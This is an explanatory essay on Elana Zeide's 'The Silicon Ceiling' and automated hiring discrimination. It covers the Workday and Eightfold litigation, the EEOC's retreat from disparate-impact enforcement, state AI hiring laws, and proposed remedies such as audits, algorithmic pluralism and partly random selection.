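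The age claim faces a further problem because two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that the ADEA does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, as HR Dive reports. Even older workers who did apply may therefore have no such claim in parts of the country. Lin's own district court reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. Workday argues that the 2017 ruling relied on deference to the EEOC, which the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright* (2024) by telling judges to interpret unclear statutes for themselves. The district court replied that the ruling had not depended on deference, and in March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal early.

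### Eightfold and credit-reporting law

Lawyers including Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in a California state court on 20 January 2026. They relied on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law instead of Title VII. Chang links that choice to Eightfold's product, which recommends candidates to a human recruiter but does not reject anyone itself, making it harder to call Eightfold the employer's agent.

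The credit-reporting law also suits Zeide's problem in a way discrimination law does not. It requires an employer to tell a person, and get their written permission, before obtaining a consumer report about them for employment purposes. If Eightfold's assessments count as consumer reports, the evaluation triggers this duty, whether or not the employer rejects the person. The plaintiff need not show that any protected group did worse, so the man with a career break could use the law too. It would do little about advertising, since a platform can leave someone out of an ad's audience without sending the employer a report on her.

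### The federal retreat

The EEOC had been turning its attention to the hiring stages that worry Zeide. An earlier draft of its enforcement plan covered automated systems that target job advertisements and recruit applicants, and Upturn's *Comments on EEOC's Draft Strategic Enforcement Plan* endorsed that coverage. In April 2024 the agency filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that Workday was an agent.

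The Trump administration has moved away from disparate-impact enforcement. On 27 January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on AI and disparate impact from its website. On 23 April President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declares a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directs agencies to give such cases, including those under Title VII, low priority. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money, including schools and colleges. Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce such rules since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001. The repeal therefore leaves students, who are half of Zeide's subject, with less protection than workers.

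The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 went further by raising a constitutional objection. The opinion is the executive branch's view of the law and does not bind the courts. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can overrule it. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

The retreat probably matters most before anyone applies. A rejected applicant can look for a lawyer, but in the advertising example nobody has a reason to complain. A case would most likely have to start with an agency investigating on its own initiative, as the 2022 case against Meta did.

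### State and city rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit of the tools and notify candidates of their use. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found fault with the city's enforcement. Even perfect enforcement would not reach the people Zeide is concerned about, because the city's rules define a candidate for employment as someone who has applied for a specific position.

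Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state has since replaced, had a similar limit. It regulated AI that played a substantial part in "consequential" decisions, meaning those that affected whether someone was given or denied something such as a job or a place in education. A platform that never shows someone an opening has arguably not denied her anything. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, but someone still has to bring the claim.

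Laws in Illinois and California cover earlier stages of hiring. Illinois makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and the statute covers recruitment as well as hiring and promotion. California's regulations of October 2025 define an employer's agent as anyone who carries out a function the employer traditionally performed, including through an automated system. One of their examples of what such a system does is directing job advertisements to targeted groups. Of these rules, California's most clearly cover both the employer and the platform in the advertising example, but a worker or the state would still need data on who saw the advertisement to prove a violation.

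## Zeide's remedies and the article's reception

Zeide wants to change more than discrimination law. In the article's abstract, Zeide calls for "new conceptualizations of harm and structural reforms". The interview with Tech Refactored gives some idea of these reforms, although Zeide admitted there to focusing, like most academics, "more on the problem than the solution".

Zeide suggested examining what job seekers see, such as advertisements and ranked lists of openings, as well as what recruiters see. She also proposed diversifying the data, providers and searches that companies use, so that fewer outcomes depend on the same ranking. Employers could also change what they expect of hiring tools and how they measure success.

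Examining what job seekers see would address the earliest part of the barrier, before anyone applies. This is practical, since outside researchers have already done it for Meta's advertisements and Chinese job boards, but they had no power to close the gaps they found. A new measure of success would probably do less, because an employer that tracked how long its recruits stayed would still learn nothing about the people it never saw.

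### Harm without a visible loss

Zeide came closer to a new conception of harm in a later piece, *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024). It reviews *The Privacy Fallacy*, a book by Ignacio Cofone, who teaches law at Oxford.

Cofone treats privacy loss as a matter of degree. When Google gets better at guessing what someone would pay for a flight, that person has lost some privacy, even if she never knows and nothing comes of it. Cofone calls the loss a harm when a company causes it without justification and for its own gain. Anything that follows, such as identity theft or a damaged reputation, is a separate consequence.

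This would let a court recognise a wrong without proof of its consequences. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a credit bureau had wrongly labelled thousands of people as potential terrorists. The Supreme Court dismissed most of their claims because they could not prove that any third party had seen the reports. That reasoning doesn't suit a ranked list of candidates, where the person in 900th place loses out because no recruiter opens her profile.

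Zeide points out, though, that Cofone's scheme still relies on liability after the event. Tools that filter which jobs, loans and courses people see can create "algorithmically disfavored castes", and neither the loss of privacy nor its consequences are easy to spot afterwards. Zeide concludes that redress may require stronger measures before the harm occurs, but does not specify them. Three years after the original article, Zeide (2026), in *Recognizing Privacy Harm*, again calls for new conceptual tools to deal with opportunities that people never see, so the new conception of harm is still only partly developed.

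It also needs more work in education. Cofone's idea of exploitation suits a company that profits from personal data, and Zeide asks how it would apply to public agencies and non-profits, including many schools and colleges, which may disregard people's autonomy even while pursuing worthwhile goals.

In *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, Cofone (2025) replies by defending a mix of private lawsuits and public enforcement. One advantage is that a regulator can penalise a company without first putting a monetary value on the harm. That would help when a woman never saw a job advertisement, since nobody can say whether she would have got the job.

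### Different vendors, same people

Diversifying hiring tools is the most concrete of Zeide's reforms. Zeide told Tech Refactored that if tools vary enough across the whole system, people ranked low by one tool may "trickle up" through another. Whether this happens depends on how the tools vary, as the invented list of 1,000 near-equal candidates shows.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 candidates have had a career break, and every vendor's model has learned from similar records to rank them below everyone else. Each vendor otherwise ranks the candidates in its own random order. Again, 20 recruiters each read 50 profiles.

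| How the recruiters choose whom to read | Profiles that at least one recruiter reads | People with a career break among them |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 use one vendor's ranking | 50 | 0 |
| Four vendors serve five recruiters each | about 184 | 0 |
| Each recruiter has a different vendor | about 613 | 0 |
| All 20 use one vendor, but each reads the top 30 and draws 20 at random from the rest | about 360 | about 34 |

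Adding vendors helps many people, but not the 100 whom every vendor marks down for the same reason. The Pymetrics study found a milder version of this among different models that used the same game results.

New data could help where new vendors do not. A test of how well people do the work, for instance, might show that a career break has made little difference. But Zeide spoke of diversifying the data that companies scrape from the internet about individuals. If that meant gathering more of it, the remedy would reduce candidates' privacy, a harm Zeide takes seriously in her later work on privacy. On Cofone's account, a candidate loses more privacy with every extra source that makes an employer more certain about her.

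Some evidence supports running more than one search. At Jobindex, women's chances were best when recruiters looked at the software's list and then searched for themselves. But the extra searching takes time, and the employer pays for it and bears the risk, while much of the benefit goes to candidates it may never hire.

### Bottlenecks

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, start from much the same worry and work out more fully what has to vary. They borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place people must pass through to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and many opportunities and comes close to an absolute bar. One employer's mild dislike of career breaks is not a severe bottleneck, but building the same dislike into every large employer's software could create one, even if it predicted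 performance quite accurately.

To illustrate the problem, Fishkin imagines a society with only one desirable occupation, warrior, and one test for entering it, taken at sixteen. Children of warriors do better on the test because their parents can feed and train them well. Giving every child the same training would make the contest fairer, but a child with a talent for music would still have no other desirable occupation to pursue. Jain and colleagues conclude that people need several routes to a good life and several ways of showing what they can do, as well as an equal chance in any one contest.

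Jain and colleagues then distinguish variety in who ends up with opportunities from variety in a model's components, its criteria, the process around it and the decision-makers. They treat the first as essential and the others as useful only so far as they bring it about. In their extreme example, a single algorithm governs everyone's prospects, but 99% of people do well and a different 1% miss out each year. They count this as variety of opportunity, despite the single decision-maker. By the same standard, the third row of the table shows a failure for people with career breaks, even though 20 vendors are competing.

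This is a useful correction to Zeide's proposal, which concentrates on the means. It also leads to a remedy that Zeide did not mention in the interview, choosing partly at random. In the last row of the table, random draws give each person outside the top 30 about a one-in-three chance of reaching at least one recruiter. The recruiters read no more profiles than before and lose almost no quality, because the candidates are nearly equal. Drawing at random lowers quality more when candidates differ, so Jain and colleagues would use it only when the predictions are too uncertain to separate people.

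Even without a lottery, some variety may be possible with very little loss of accuracy. Jain and colleagues note that models built for the same purpose can be about equally accurate and still disagree about individuals, so two employers could use different models without either getting worse predictions. Concentration among vendors makes this variety less likely, and Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same screening service.

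Jain and colleagues propose that the EEOC collect information on which candidates employers reject and how much those rejections fall on the same people across a job sector. Such an audit could show that software across a sector rejects people with employment gaps, and might lead to a simple protection, such as space on the application form to explain a gap caused by illness or childcare. If the audit found direct competitors relying on one algorithm, the Federal Trade Commission could consider whether that harmed competition.

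Such an audit would detect the repeated rejections at the centre of Zeide's argument, including those of people whom discrimination law does not protect. Because it counts rejections, it would miss anyone who never applied. It also depends on an agency that has since withdrawn its guidance on AI and disparate impact, so a state regulator seems a more likely auditor for now.

### Audits and unfinished applications

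Ajunwa (2021), in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, puts the responsibility on employers. Pauline Kim had argued that the law permits employers to audit their algorithms for discrimination. Ajunwa, then a law professor at the University of North Carolina, argues that the spirit of discrimination law requires them to. In her view, employers have a duty of care to avoid practices that restrict equal opportunity, and those that choose to use hiring software can meet that duty only by auditing it regularly.

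Ajunwa opens with two job seekers who cannot complete an online application. A mother enters the hours she can work, nine to three on weekdays, in a shop's form and cannot continue. A 53-year-old man cannot select his graduation year because the menu goes back only to 2000. Both give up, and the software may keep no record of their attempts.

These are small examples of exclusion before any formal decision, and they show why Ajunwa pairs audits with duties to keep records and data. If the employer had to keep unfinished applications, an auditor could notice that people over 45 kept stopping at the same menu. Ajunwa's proposal is one of the few that would create evidence at a point where Zeide says there is none.

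Ajunwa also proposes that employers audit themselves and that an outside body, public or private, award a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark" to systems that pass its checks. Unions would bargain over what data employers collect, which criteria they use and whether workers can take their data elsewhere. Unions would also try to prevent "algorithmic blackballing", which Jain and colleagues equate with the same people losing out repeatedly.

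Audits suit the part of the barrier that an employer controls, from its application form to its shortlist. They would do less about how a platform chooses who sees a job, because the people it leaves out never reach the form. New York City's audit law has the same limitation. An employer's audit of its own system also wouldn't show that other employers had turned down the same applicants, so the sector-wide audit that Jain and colleagues want would be a valuable addition.

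### Who has used the article

By July 2026, SSRN had recorded 627 downloads of "The Silicon Ceiling" and 3,827 views of its abstract. That is about 15 downloads a month over three and a half years, though the count excludes readers who used the law review or a legal database.

There is little sign so far that other scholars have built on "The Silicon Ceiling". A 2026 article in *Lex Electronica* cites it, but that article is Zeide's own *Recognizing Privacy Harm*, written for a collection about Cofone's book. There, Zeide uses unseen exclusion as one of three problems for Cofone's theory, alongside surveillance meant to protect people and conflicts between privacy values. The 2024 review makes the same argument about exclusion without naming "The Silicon Ceiling". In the second part of the reply, Cofone credits Zeide on the harm that inferences can do but does not discuss the disfavoured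 castes.

A few web searches found no independent work that cites the article and no sustained critique of it. The searches did not cover a citation database and may well have missed some citations. *Algorithmic Pluralism* does not list Zeide in its references, although it covers a closely related subject and was revised in 2024. Zeide was part of the wider discussion, since Ajunwa thanks Zeide for comments on the auditing article. The closest thing to a direct challenge is Hurwitz's question, raised before the article was published, about why rivals do not hire overlooked candidates.

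### Other silicon ceilings

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) also use the phrase "silicon ceiling", in *The Silicon Ceiling: Auditing GPT's Race and Gender Biases in Hiring*, to mean bias against marginalised people that computing processes perpetuate. They derive it from the glass ceiling and cite Ajunwa, Rieke and Bogen, but not Zeide.

They tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so their results reflect that period. In one experiment, they gave it résumés for ten occupations, changing only the name, and asked for scores out of 100. On overall rating, résumés with names associated with Asian, Black and Hispanic people scored between 0.75 and 1.14 points lower than those with White names. They found no significant gap by race when they asked how likely the model would be to interview or hire the person.

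In the other experiment, they supplied only a name and asked the model to write the résumé, and the differences were larger. Résumés for White women's names listed about 16 months less work experience than those for White men's names. This gender gap was much smaller for Black and Hispanic names and disappeared for Asian names. Although the prompt said the person was applying for a job in the United States, 15 of 80 résumés for Asian names listed education and work in Asia, while none for White or Black names listed either outside the United States.

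Armstrong and colleagues studied one model's outputs, not agreement among many tools. Even so, a gap of one point in a hundred could move someone far down a list of closely matched candidates.

The UN Global Compact, a United Nations initiative on responsible business, also has an article called "The Silicon Ceiling", but uses the phrase for the risk that generative AI will displace jobs held mostly by women.
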